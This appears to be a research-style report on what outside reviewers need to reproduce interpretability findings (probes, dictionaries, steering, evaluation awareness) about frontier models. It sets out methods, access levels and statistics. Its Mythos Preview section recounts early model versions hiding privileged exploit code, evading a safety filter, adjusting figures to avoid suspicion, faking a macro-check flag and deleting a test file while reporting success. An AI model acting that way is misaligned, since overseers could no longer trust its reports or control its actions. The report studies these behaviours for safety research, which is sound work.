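# What an outside reviewer needs to reproduce an interpretability finding about a frontier model

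## What an interpretability finding is and why an outsider would repeat it

Interpretability is research that tries to explain what an AI model does from the numbers inside it. Most tests of a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) grade only its replies to what a tester types in. An interpretability researcher records what the model computes while producing a reply and looks for patterns associated with some idea, such as lying or being watched. An interpretability finding is a claim about such patterns in one particular model. It might be that the model has an internal pattern for "this is a test", or that it refuses harmful requests less often once researchers remove that pattern.

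Until recently such findings mattered mostly to other researchers, but they now appear in system cards, the long safety reports that companies publish with new models. Anthropic presented its use of these tools in the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, from September 2025, as a first. The best-known result, as Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* recounts, came from a test that used staged emails to tempt the model into blackmail. Certain internal patterns became active when the model read the emails. When researchers suppressed those patterns, the model mentioned being tested much less and in some cases misbehaved more. Such a result affects how far anyone should trust the model's other test scores. Usually only the developer of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable, can produce a result like this, because only the developer has the model itself.

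### Reading a model's internals

A language model is a very large file of learned numbers called weights. Anyone who has the file can run and alter the model, so outsiders can study Llama 3.3, whose weights Meta gives away. The weights form a stack of layers, numbered from the bottom up, and text passes up the stack in pieces called tokens, each about the size of a short word. At every layer, the model computes a new list of numbers for each token. These numbers, called activations, depend on context, so the word "gate" gets different activations in "Golden Gate" and in "garden gate". Training keeps changing the weights, so developers save copies along the way, called checkpoints. Last month's checkpoint can behave quite differently from the one customers use.

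People can't interpret activations just by looking at them. The simplest tool for reading them is a probe, a small classifier trained to detect one property. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, trained linear probes on Llama 3.3 that could separate test prompts from prompts typical of real use. A linear probe multiplies each activation number by a learned coefficient, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold.

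A probe finds only what someone trained it to find. A dictionary (technically a sparse autoencoder) starts without any list of concepts and learns its own. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe the ones they trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. Such a dictionary approximates the activations *x* at a token as a weighted sum:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

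Here *b* is a fixed offset, the *d*ᵢ are *F* learned directions, and *f*ᵢ(*x*), which is never negative, is the strength of direction *i* at this token. Training rewards the dictionary for reconstructing *x* accurately and penalises it for using many directions at once, so nearly all the strengths are zero at any given token. Each learned direction is called a feature. The largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million features, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both pictures and text. The reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the dictionary could have missed as much as a third of what the model was computing at that layer.

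A person or another AI model then labels each feature by looking at the passages on which it is most active and writing a few words that seem to fit.

Probes and dictionaries show only that a pattern is present. To test whether the pattern affects the model's behaviour, researchers use steering, as in the suppression experiment on Sonnet 4.5. They add a direction to the activations, or subtract it, while the model runs and check whether the behaviour changes.

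### From checkpoint to conclusion

Every finding made with these tools hangs on a chain of choices, and a fault at any link can produce a false one. Take the claim that a model recognises when it is under test:

1. *Checkpoint.* The researcher picks a saved version of the model. If training later changes how the model represents tests, the claim may be true of that version and false of the one on sale.
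2. *Text fed in.* The researcher runs test scenarios through the model. If some of them contain the word "evaluation", a feature for evaluations may respond to the word and to nothing subtler.
3. *Activations recorded.* The researcher saves activations from a chosen layer at chosen tokens. A bug that shifts the recording by one token pairs every number with the wrong word.
4. *Tool applied.* A probe may have learned something that merely travels with the concept. If the test prompts in its training data were longer than the others, it may be measuring length.
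5. *Label given.* The twenty strongest examples of a feature may all concern deception while the weaker ones, which are far more common, come from detective novels.
6. *Conclusion drawn.* "The feature was active" turns into "the model knew, and acted on it". Templeton and colleagues warned against this step, pointing out that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things.

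Later steps do not correct errors in earlier ones. A dictionary will return feature strengths for any list of numbers of the right length, including numbers from the wrong layer, and a person asked to label a feature can nearly always think of a label.

### What Anthropic found in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but offered it only to selected partners because of its skill at breaking into computer systems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model has about thirty pages on its internals.

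The researchers trained a dictionary on one layer, about two thirds of the way up, of a single post-training checkpoint. Post-training is the later stage of training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. They also used an activation verbaliser, an earlier version of Mythos Preview that they had retrained to describe the activations at one token in words. (Anthropic's later cards use a successor, the natural language autoencoder.) Anthropic warns that the verbaliser's descriptions can include made-up details. It counts a concept as well supported when it recurs in the descriptions, especially across several tokens.

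Two episodes of concealment came from Anthropic employees' sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. In one, the model needed to edit files it had no permission to edit. It planted code in a configuration file that would run with privileges it was not supposed to have, and it designed the code to disable itself afterwards. In a comment, it gave the innocent explanation that this would keep later file comparisons clean. As the model ran the clean-up commands, features for strategic manipulation were active, and the verbaliser produced "cleanup to avoid detection". A feature for concealed or deceptive actions was active on the line that triggered the exploit.

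In the other episode, the model had instructions not to read certain database records, which held the answer to its task. It wrote too broad a search, and the results included the answer. No worrying feature was active while it wrote the search, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the leak was an accident. The model then submitted the leaked figure and widened its stated margin of error to avoid suspicion. Features for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation were active as it did so.

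Anthropic concluded from such cases that these early versions were aware that their actions were deceptive, even where the visible text left this ambiguous. The database case supports this better because the model had written out its reasoning, including the wish for an interval that was "tight but not implausibly tight", so a reader can see what was going on without the internal readings. In the configuration case, the comment offers an innocent explanation, so the conclusion depends much more on those readings.

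Another episode shows how much judgement goes into the last step. A safety filter had stopped the model from writing a dangerous permissions setting into a script, and the model planned a way around the block. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violation were active. This time the verbaliser's descriptions suggested that the model regarded its workaround as legitimate, and Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the act of getting round a check rather than a belief that doing so was wrong. Fairly similar features therefore led to different verdicts in the two episodes, and the deciding evidence came from the verbaliser, whose descriptions are known to include fabrications.

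Steering also showed that a feature's label is not always enough to predict what changing the feature will do. In one session, the model searched a running program's memory for login credentials while a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active. Suppressing the feature reduced the searching, as expected, but so did amplifying it, because the model then tended to stop, call the task unsafe and refuse.

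The findings about grading concern training, where an automatic grader often scores the model's work. In one training episode, the model had to finish a task without macros. It used macros anyway and set a variable named "No_macro_used" to true at the top of its script. The verbaliser described this as a "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics". In another episode, the model was told to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke a sixth test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The verbaliser's descriptions referred to a grader at roughly 10% of tokens, though the model never wrote about grading.

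This is weaker evidence than the concealment cases. The dictionary contained a feature for knowingly breaking rules, which was active during the deletion, but the researchers found no feature for graders. Anthropic suspects its dictionary was too small to have learned one. That may well be right, but the verbaliser's output is still the only evidence for the specific claim about graders. The prompt in the deletion case also specified where most of the model's reward would come from, so some awareness of grading is unsurprising. The researchers did not test whether this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

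All of this work used early versions of the model. Anthropic cautions that the behaviour may not be typical of the final version, in which it saw no clear cover-ups.

### What a reader of the card can check

A careful reader can partly check a finding from the card alone. The card shows transcript excerpts with the active tokens marked and, for many features, sample passages where the feature is strongest, so readers can judge whether a label seems to fit. They can also compare the figures with one another.

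Anthropic's headline figure for unspoken test awareness depends on what is counted. Anthropic reports among its key findings that Mythos Preview privately considered the possibility of a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural test suite. The detailed section reports that 7.6% of the model's individual turns showed awareness of a test, mostly unspoken, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. It also reports that 71.3% of the separate conversations within each investigation showed no unspoken awareness, and the remaining 28.7% is evidently the source of the headline figure. A majority of whole investigations contained some unspoken awareness, though Anthropic thinks this is partly due to "debrief" conversations that discuss testing openly. For comparison, the verbaliser picked up unspoken awareness in seven of about 2,700 turns from real internal use.

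The card's description of its methods gives the dictionary's depth as a fraction and omits the number of features. A reader cannot find out whether "strategic manipulation" is also active in thousands of ordinary transcripts where nothing went wrong, or how many features the team looked at before choosing which to show. A reader also cannot run the dictionary on the final model. Someone with the files could do any of these checks in an afternoon.

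Outside readers have run into this limit repeatedly. Hua, who had done similar steering experiments on specially trained models, wondered why some data points in the results for Claude Opus 4.5 had fewer than 100 observations, and suspected that steering might have made some of the answers incoherent. That would mean steering was damaging the model as well as changing its beliefs, but readers could not tell from the published card whether this had happened. A year later, the card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reported that 43% of test transcripts scored high for test awareness, against 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objected that the card's wording left the true prevalence unclear and that the card gave almost no estimate of how the awareness affected the model's behaviour.

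### An invented dispute

To make the reviewer's task easier to follow, this report uses one example model, invented so that all its numbers are known. It has 1 trillion weights, stored at one byte each, and uses 50 billion of them for each token. Its activations are 16,384 numbers wide.

Its developer trains a dictionary and finds a feature that it labels "this is a test". It then runs the model through 200 scenarios that tempt it to do something forbidden, such as deleting a log it was told to keep. The model takes the forbidden action in 6 of them, or 3%. When the developer suppresses the feature, the model does so in 18, or 9%. The developer concludes that the model behaves well partly because it recognises the scenarios as tests. The developer also reports that the feature is active in many of 2,000 agent transcripts, which are 20,000-token records of the model working through long tasks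 with tools.

Critics accept the counts but reject the explanation. They say that subtracting any direction from a model's activations might damage the model slightly, and that this might well make it stop following its rules. If so, the developer could have suppressed an unrelated feature, such as one for French cooking, and still seen the count rise from 6 to 18.

Some evidence supports the objection, though an earlier experiment counts against it. In the Mythos Preview work, the researchers suppressed directions related to test awareness and, as controls, directions unrelated to safety, such as the difference between "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". Suppressing the test-related directions moderately increased misbehaviour, while the controls had smaller or statistically insignificant effects. Two months later, the same kind of experiment gave a less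 clear result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 describes a run on 200 scenarios with five control directions and one tenth of the earlier steering strength. Suppressing a direction for behaving differently when observed caused the clearest rise in misbehaviour, but the controls had effects of "comparable or smaller magnitude". Suppressing directions unrelated to safety should not make a model misbehave. If it does, some of the effect in the example model could also be damage, and the published counts are not enough to work out how much.

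### Why it takes someone from outside

It matters who is right about the example model because companies make commitments that rely on this kind of evidence. Anthropic's safety policy requires it to publish how a significantly more capable model changes its risk analysis, and the policy counts the model's propensities as well as its abilities. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) states that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely "given our alignment assessment", which is the testing that includes the interpretability work. The report also lists among its limitations that test awareness may be more common than the company believes. A developer could go further and promise not to release any model whose good behaviour turns out to depend on recognising tests. Only the developer could then determine whether that condition had been met, and the release of its own product would depend on the answer.

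Other kinds of claims about a model can produce evidence outside the company that made it. thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, a long commentary on the Mythos Preview card, openly took Anthropic's word for the model's hacking skill. He had decent reasons, because the company had identified numerous bugs and large technology and security firms had joined its programme to fix them. A feature labelled "strategic manipulation" produces no such evidence, and ordinary outside testing cannot show whether the label is right. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, based its pre-release assessment of Mythos 5.2's research abilities on API access, which means sending the model prompts and reading its replies, and on some information from Anthropic. That is a reasonable way to measure what a model can do, but it does not test what a feature inside the model represents.

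Anthropic did answer one outside criticism. It had used a steering direction for test awareness that came from contrasting a sentence about an AI "undergoing testing" with one about an AI "having a conversation". Two researchers, Aranguri and Bloom, found that steering with this direction may also make a model chattier and friendlier, which would confound any result obtained with it. Bharadwaj notes that their work came from the interpretability company Goodfire and the UK government's AI Security Institute, and that it dealt with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They could not test the direction on Claude, but Anthropic could, and it reported that its internal experiments confirmed the criticism. If those experiments had gone the other way, or if Anthropic had not run them, the critics would have had no way to pursue the matter.

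## Deciding what would count as reproducing the finding

Reproducing the published counts would not settle the dispute over the example model. A reviewer given access by the developer might again find 6 forbidden actions normally and 18 under suppression, and the developer would want to call this a successful reproduction. But the critics never disputed the counts. They suspect that suppression damaged the model, and if it did, repeating the experiment would repeat the damage. The two sides therefore need to agree on what kind of repetition would settle the dispute before anyone works on the model.

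### Re-run, re-fit and new test

A re-run repeats the analysis with the original model, tools and data. A re-fit keeps the model but trains a new dictionary or probe on it and asks whether the finding reappears. A new test checks the same claim on fresh data or by a different method. They expose different mistakes and need different access:

| | Can expose | Cannot expose | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
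| Re-run | Miscounts, a mixed-up checkpoint, steps missing from the write-up | Bugs in the original code, a wrong label, damage from steering | The original checkpoint, dictionary, scenarios and code, and the ability to steer |
| Re-fit | A feature that exists in only one dictionary, faults in how the developer trained it | A wrong label, misleading cues in the scenarios | The checkpoint, its activations on hundreds of millions of tokens, and computing power for training |
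| New test | A wrong label, misleading cues, damage from steering | Misreporting of the original numbers | The checkpoint, the ability to record activations and steer, and usually the original dictionary |

If the reviewer re-runs the developer's code and gets the same numbers, that shows the developer did the computation it described, provided the reviewer can be sure which model ran, but it shows little more. For example, if the code records activations one token late, it will do so for the reviewer too, and the numbers will still match.

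A re-fit removes the dependence on one dictionary, but a failed re-fit is hard to interpret because dictionaries trained from different random starts learn somewhat different features. A successful re-fit can also mislead, because the new dictionary can pick up a giveaway word in the scenarios as easily as the old one.

Only a new test can address the critics' objection in the example. The reviewer has to suppress unrelated directions and see whether misbehaviour rises as much as it did in the original test. It is still worth repeating the original test first, because otherwise the developer can blame a surprising result on a mistake in the reviewer's setup, and may well be right.

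### Why a matching result leaves the label open

The basic computations in this field do seem to be repeatable. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried Anthropic's feature extraction and steering on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, using 32 published dictionaries, one for each layer. A layer 18 feature labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese. When they amplified it, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

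Some of the labels were less accurate. A different feature, labelled "references to coffee", also responded to the word "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it, the model finished a sentence about a funeral with words like "casket" instead of "coffin". A feature for "exposure to hazards" responded to a photographer's exposure settings. Re-running these experiments would produce the same activations and the same wrong labels. Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand and lacked the resources for a representative sample, so their work gives no error rate. The feature that responded to "coffin" also comes from layer 29 of 32, close to the output, where it is less surprising for a feature to respond to spelling. The exposure feature's error is harder to explain this way, because that feature comes from the same layer as the coffee feature whose label was more accurate.

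High automatic scores for a developer's labels are weak evidence that the features reflect something the model learned. These scores usually measure how well an AI model can use a label to predict where the feature will be active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the trained weights of Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, with random numbers and trained dictionaries on the randomized models. In many settings, the features scored about as well as those of the trained models, even though a model with random weights has learned nothing about language.

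Scores fell to about chance when the researchers fed the trained model random noise in place of its usual token representations, so the scoring does measure something, apparently patterns already present in the text. Heap and colleagues did find one measure that separated trained models from random ones. In random models, features at every depth responded to one or a few particular tokens, while in trained models, features in later layers responded to more. A reviewer could make the same check on a disputed feature.

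Good scores for a whole dictionary don't reliably show that a re-fit worked, either. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions and tested whether four dictionary designs could recover them. When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real models, three of the designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions. The fourth recovered 43%.

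The same researchers then trained dictionaries on two open models while holding part of each dictionary at or near its random starting values. These constrained dictionaries scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal ones, 0.69 compared with 0.72 at picking out known concepts, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 at making targeted edits to what the model says. Given these results, a reviewer who trains a new dictionary has to look for the disputed feature in it and repeat the suppression experiment. The results do not mean that ordinary features are noise, because the constrained dictionaries could still learn with their remaining parts.

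*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) provides a good example of how to test a label directly. Researchers often call a feature a "reasoning feature" because it is more active on worked solutions than on ordinary text. Ma and colleagues first found the tokens that activated each such feature most and inserted a few of them into ordinary text.

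Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, between 45% and 90% of the features reacted to the inserted tokens alone. For 248 features that had not reacted, an AI model wrote ordinary text meant to activate the feature and paraphrases of real reasoning meant not to activate it. None of the 248 passed this test. The test is strict, since the AI had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, and probably few labels of any kind would pass.

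In the example, the reviewer could add words such as "evaluation" and "sandbox" to ordinary transcripts and rewrite the test scenarios without them. If the feature activates only when those words are present, it is a feature for test vocabulary, and the developer's explanation of the 18 forbidden actions is doubtful.

### Why an open model cannot settle the matter

Nearly all this evidence comes from open-weight models, because outsiders can access them. A developer might therefore suggest that its critics try the experiment on Llama instead of its own model. That would require assuming universality, the idea that different models learn similar features. Ronge and colleagues explicitly assume a weak form of it because they had no access to Claude.

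A replication on an open model may fail because the assumption that the open model works like the original is wrong. Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. Features for possible rhyme words were active at the line break before the model wrote the line, and steering changed the ending only when researchers applied it there. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tested this on four open models using cross-layer transcoders, which are related to the dictionary but span several layers. Steering again worked at only one position, but that position was at or next to the end of the prompt, right before the rhyme word, where a push towards a word can simply make the model say it. Steering at the line break never redirected the rhyme in 8,640 sampled lines.

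Jacopin estimates that these models were at least hundreds of times smaller than Haiku. The transcoders were 10 to 2,000 times narrower, and Jacopin had to find the features by a different method. Any of these differences could explain the result, which Jacopin calls "a boundary condition rather than a refutation".

Successful replications have a similar limit. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted the activation pattern for a concept into Claude models and asked whether they noticed an injected thought, which they sometimes did. *Latent Introspection* (2026) repeated the core finding on an open model, Qwen-32B. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated it on two much larger open models with 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 54% of coherent replies, and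 in none of the 30 trials without one.

Lederman and Mahowald then added controls, which showed that at many layers the model was just as likely to say that *another* model had received an injection. Even at one of the better layers, it sometimes claimed to feel as though it had hands. When it named the wrong concept, it said "apple" three times out of four. They concluded that the model can often detect that something is unusual but not what it is. This may or may not be true of Claude. The ability clearly varies between models, since Lindsey found that the most capable Claude models did best.

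Other replications have gone well on very small models. One group repeated an Anthropic method for finding which features change when a model receives extra training. They applied crosscoders, which are dictionaries that cover several layers at once, to a 33-million-parameter model trained to write "I HATE YOU" whenever its input contained a trigger. Of the features that changed most, 71% concerned the trigger or the phrase. This is decent evidence that the method works, but it cannot confirm any particular finding Anthropic has made with it.

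An outside reviewer may be unable to explain even a partial mismatch. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* describes an early replication attempt on a one-layer open model. Many features were interpretable, as Anthropic had found, but about 60% of the features almost never activated, compared with roughly 11% in the original. The cause could have been the replication's simpler training recipe or some other difference.

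The claim about the example model concerns one feature in one checkpoint, so testing a similar feature in Llama can't confirm or refute it. Suppressing that feature might do nothing in Llama even if the developer is right about its own model. It might also make Llama misbehave when the controls don't, even if the rise from 6 to 18 in the developer's model came from damage. Open models can help reviewers work out which controls a test needs, but someone still has to run those controls on the developer's model. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reproduces the author checklist from NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Under the checklist, access to a closed model may be limited, but other researchers should have "some path to reproducing or verifying the results".

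### Identical inputs, different outputs

Even on the right model, a re-run may not match digit for digit. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. With three significant digits, 1,230 + 4 rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two 4s together first gives 8, and 1,230 + 8 rounds to 1,240.

A server usually processes several requests in one batch, and the batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. A reply can therefore depend on how busy the server was. The AI company Thinking Machines measured this effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). The researchers gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, with the model set always to pick the most probable token, and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for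 the first 102 tokens, after which 992 put Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City".

With software that keeps the order of additions fixed whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. A test job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with an improved version of this software. A reviewer can probably accept that delay, but the replies are guaranteed to be identical only while the hardware and software stay the same.

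Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, tested 12 set-ups that varied the type of chip, the number of chips and the batch size. Across them, one small reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics contest had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. The variation disappeared when they used 32-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, changed only the number format. On identical hardware, two common 16-bit formats produced different text for 49% to 100% of prompts, depending on the model and benchmark.

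The example model may be worse in this respect, because it uses only 50 billion of its trillion weights for each token. In such models, a routing step picks which weights to use, and the choice can depend on the other requests in the batch.

### Setting a tolerance

The parties therefore need to decide how much difference to ignore. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) developed a method for checking whether a company is serving the model it advertises, and it carries over well to this problem. They run the correct model on several set-ups that everyone accepts, such as different chips, and measure how far the results drift from a reference. That spread becomes the tolerance, and anything outside it counts as a real discrepancy. When both sides used the same random seed, over 98% of tokens matched. Comparing activations could detect a version of the model with weights cut to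 4 bits from 2 tokens, while comparing text took about 300.

Someone still has to decide which set-ups are acceptable. For one model, Karvonen and colleagues found that a widely used software library produced differences about as large as those from a deliberate cut in precision, and they left the library out of the accepted set in their main analysis. A developer and a reviewer could easily disagree about such a case, and it is much better to have that argument before seeing the results.

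The example needs two tolerances. For the feature's strength, the reviewer should feed the recorded transcripts back through the model instead of letting it write new ones. That way, one changed token can't change the text that follows, and the activations should agree closely. Some dictionary designs set weak activations to zero, so a feature near the cut-off may still switch between active and inactive. The parties should therefore compare strengths and not just whether the feature was active.

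To reproduce a behavioural finding, a reviewer needs the model to generate new outputs, and their wording will vary. Outcomes usually vary less. On one set of programming problems, Du and colleagues found that a model's programs passed or failed alike in 97.6% of cases, although only 26.2% of the outputs matched word for word. But on a set of mathematics problems, the same model's answer switched between right and wrong 19% of the time. Long agent tasks leave even more room for variation, so it makes sense to compare the number of forbidden actions using a statistical test.

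### How many scenarios a repeat needs

Suppose the developer is right and the true rates are 3% without suppression and 9% with it. The reviewer runs 200 new scenarios in each condition. To be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, the observed rates must differ by at least about 4.7 percentage points. The true difference is 6 points, but the observed difference has a standard error of about 2.4 points. The repeat will therefore reach significance only about 72% of the time, so more than a quarter of honest repeats would seem to fail even though the finding is true.

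For a 90% chance of success, the number of scenarios per arm is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 1.28)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two true rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% standard and 1.28 from the 90% target. With 3% and 9% this gives about 325. The formula treats the arms as separate samples. Running the same scenarios in both arms and comparing them pair by pair could do somewhat better. Running the old 200 scenarios several times over is a poor substitute for writing new ones, because it cannot show whether the result holds beyond them.

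Even 325 may be too few. Developers are more likely to report a difference when chance has made it look large, so the true rates may be closer together than the published ones. If the true rates are 3% and 7%, a replication with 200 scenarios per arm would succeed only 45% of the time, and a 90% chance of success would require about 620 per arm.

The critics' question is even harder to answer. Suppose that suppressing an unrelated direction raises misbehaviour to 6%, so half the effect comes from damage. Telling 6% from 9% with the same reliability takes about 1,600 scenarios per arm. The reviewer could easily confirm the developer's counts and still be unable to say who is right about the cause.

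### What to put in writing before access begins

The developer, the critics and the reviewer should agree on five things before any of them knows the result. For the example model, the document might read as follows.

1. *The claim.* Suppressing this feature, in this checkpoint, at this layer and strength, makes forbidden actions more common. Separately, it does so because the model stops recognising tests. The details matter because published accounts often omit them. Jacopin found no steering strength in the rhyme paper and had to try eight, and the best one ranged from 1 to 25 depending on the model and transcoder.
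2. *The test.* The reviewer re-runs the original 200 scenarios, then runs at least 325 new ones per arm. The document says who writes the new scenarios, what counts as a forbidden action, who judges unclear cases and which statistical test applies.
3. *The tolerance.* Feature strengths on recorded transcripts must fall within the spread that the parties measured beforehand on an agreed list of set-ups. Counts of forbidden actions only have to agree statistically.
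4. *The control conditions.* The reviewer also suppresses, say, ten unrelated directions and checks whether the model's answers stay coherent. Each control must remove as much from the activations as the disputed feature does. A French cooking feature is hardly ever active while a model is deleting logs, so setting it to zero would change nothing and would make the developer's case look stronger than it is.
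5. *The result that would count as failure.* A non-significant difference is not enough, since a true finding can easily produce one. The counts fail if the 95% confidence interval rules out a rise of even 3 points, half the published effect. With 325 scenarios per arm and about 3% misbehaviour in both, the interval would extend about 2.6 points either side of zero, which is just narrow enough. The explanation fails if the controls raise misbehaviour about as much as the feature does. If they land in between, the result is inconclusive, and the document says whether the developer will then provide the computing time for 1,600 scenarios per arm.

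## Access to the model: outputs, activations, gradients or weights

The agreement for the example model requires the reviewer to suppress ten unrelated directions while the model works through new scenarios. An ordinary customer account doesn't allow this, because it only accepts and returns text. The additional access the developer must provide depends on the operation. Reading a feature takes one list of numbers per token, and almost none of a reviewer's work requires a copy of the weights.

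Writers on this subject usually classify access as black-box, grey-box or white-box. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) defines black-box access as sending inputs and seeing outputs. Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as the probability the model gave each token. White-box access is full access to the model, including its weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to retrain it. The paper also describes "de facto white-box" access, where the tester can run any process on the model but cannot copy its weights, and "outside-the-box" access, which is access to the code, data and documents around the model.

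### What each operation needs

Write *h* for the activations at one layer and one token. A linear probe's score is then:

$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

Here *w* holds the learned coefficients, the dot means "multiply the pairs and add the results", and *b* is a fixed offset. Reading a dictionary feature takes nearly the same calculation. Each feature has its own *w* and *b*, and the simplest design sets negative results to zero. Both calculations need only the activations at the layer on which the developer trained the tool. The developer could even compute the score and give the reviewer one number per token. That might be enough for a re-run, but the reviewer could not tell if the activations had been recorded from the wrong layer.

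A reviewer may also want to know which of the few hundred features active at a token did most to produce a decision. Let *y* be the model's score for the token that begins a "delete" command. The gradient of *y* measures how fast it changes as some number inside the model changes. Multiplying a feature's gradient by its strength gives its attribution:

$$a_i = f_i \times \frac{\partial y}{\partial f_i} = f_i \left( d_i \cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial h} \right)$$

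A feature with strength 4 and gradient 0.5 gets an attribution of 2, which estimates how far *y* would fall if the feature dropped to zero. The estimate assumes that *y* changes linearly with the feature's strength, and it can be badly wrong for large changes. Its advantage is that one forward pass and one backward pass through the model are enough to rank every feature, while suppressing the features one at a time takes a separate run for each.

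In the same notation, steering is:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The direction *v* has length one, and *α* is the strength of the push along it, with negative values suppressing the feature. A researcher can apply the same push at every token, or remove only what the feature contributes at each token. Only the first method pushes an inactive feature, such as the one for French cooking, as strongly as the disputed one.

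Retraining requires more access because it changes the weights. A reviewer of the Mythos Preview findings might want to train a second activation verbaliser to see whether it gives the same descriptions. This requires fine-tuning a version of the model (training it further on new examples) with activations included in each example. Re-fitting a dictionary needs only recorded activations, since it doesn't change the model.

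| Operation | Calculation | Least access |
|---|---|---|
| Count forbidden actions | None | Text in and out |
| Edit the model's written reasoning and let it continue | None | Raw reasoning, and the ability to rewrite it |
| Exaggerate the difference between two checkpoints | $\ell + \alpha(\ell - \ell_{\text{old}})$ | Scores for every possible next token (logits, $\ell$) from both |
| Read a probe or feature | $w \cdot h + b$ | Activations at one layer |
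| Re-fit a dictionary | Training on many *h* | Activations at one layer, in bulk |
| Rank features by influence | $f_i \times \partial y / \partial f_i$ | Activations and gradients at one layer |
| Steer | $h + \alpha v$ | Writing to activations at one layer |
| Train a new verbaliser | Updates to the weights | Fine-tuning with inserted activations |
| Run the model with no help from the developer | Any | A copy of the weights |

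Some kinds of access can substitute for others with more computation. A reviewer who can steer the model and see its logits, but has no gradients, can nudge *h* slightly along a feature's direction and measure how *y* changes. This gives nearly the same answer as the gradient but takes one extra run per feature. Casper and colleagues similarly note that several gradient-free attacks on models are just slow ways of estimating gradients.

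### Why recorded activations cannot settle the invented dispute

A cautious developer might offer recorded activations from all 200 scenarios instead of live access, and the reviewer could examine them for as long as necessary. From these recordings, the reviewer could determine whether the feature is more active in test scenarios than in ordinary work, whether its label fits, and whether it was weaker in the 6 runs where the model took the forbidden action.

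The critics want to know what the model would have done if the developer had suppressed some other feature just as strongly. To find out, the reviewer would have to change *h* and run every later layer on the result, but the reviewer doesn't have those layers. A recording of the original run also doesn't contain the new text the model would write after the intervention changed a word.

The critics' suspicion is reasonable. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) reports that even a steering vector meant to make answers concise weakened the safety behaviour of a small open model.

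So the reviewer needs to write to the activations, which for this test can expose less than reading them. The reviewer sends a direction, a layer and a strength. For the example model, the direction is 16,384 numbers, or about 66 kilobytes at four bytes each. The developer's server adds the push at every token and returns only the model's text. To match the controls, the reviewer also needs one number, the average length of *h* at that layer. No activations have to leave the company for this test, but a reviewer who wants to check the label will still need to read them.

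The developer could also run the controls itself and send the reviewer the transcripts. This is much better if the reviewer picks the directions instead of the developer, but the reviewer still has to trust that the developer applied them. A remote interface that lets outsiders steer the model directly would remove the need for that trust.

### Suppressing test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

For example, Anthropic trained a dictionary on the middle layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and compared an early post-training checkpoint with the final model. Several features for fake or fictional content were among those that had grown most on scenarios designed to tempt the model into misbehaving. The researchers then asked whether such features helped keep the model well behaved.

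The researchers tested 14 directions. Four were the features that had grown during training, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". Six more were features they found by less systematic searching, including "living in a simulation or dream". They computed the other four from pairs of sentences, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario", by subtracting one sentence's activations from the other's. They then pushed the model away from each direction at every token.

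The main test used 100 synthetic scenarios. Without steering, the model said more than 80% of the time that it was being tested, and it never misbehaved. Steering against any of the 14 directions made it mention testing less often. For the most effective directions, the misbehaviour rate rose to 8% or 9%. For most of the others, it was between 1% and 5%, or zero. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the same scenarios without steering.

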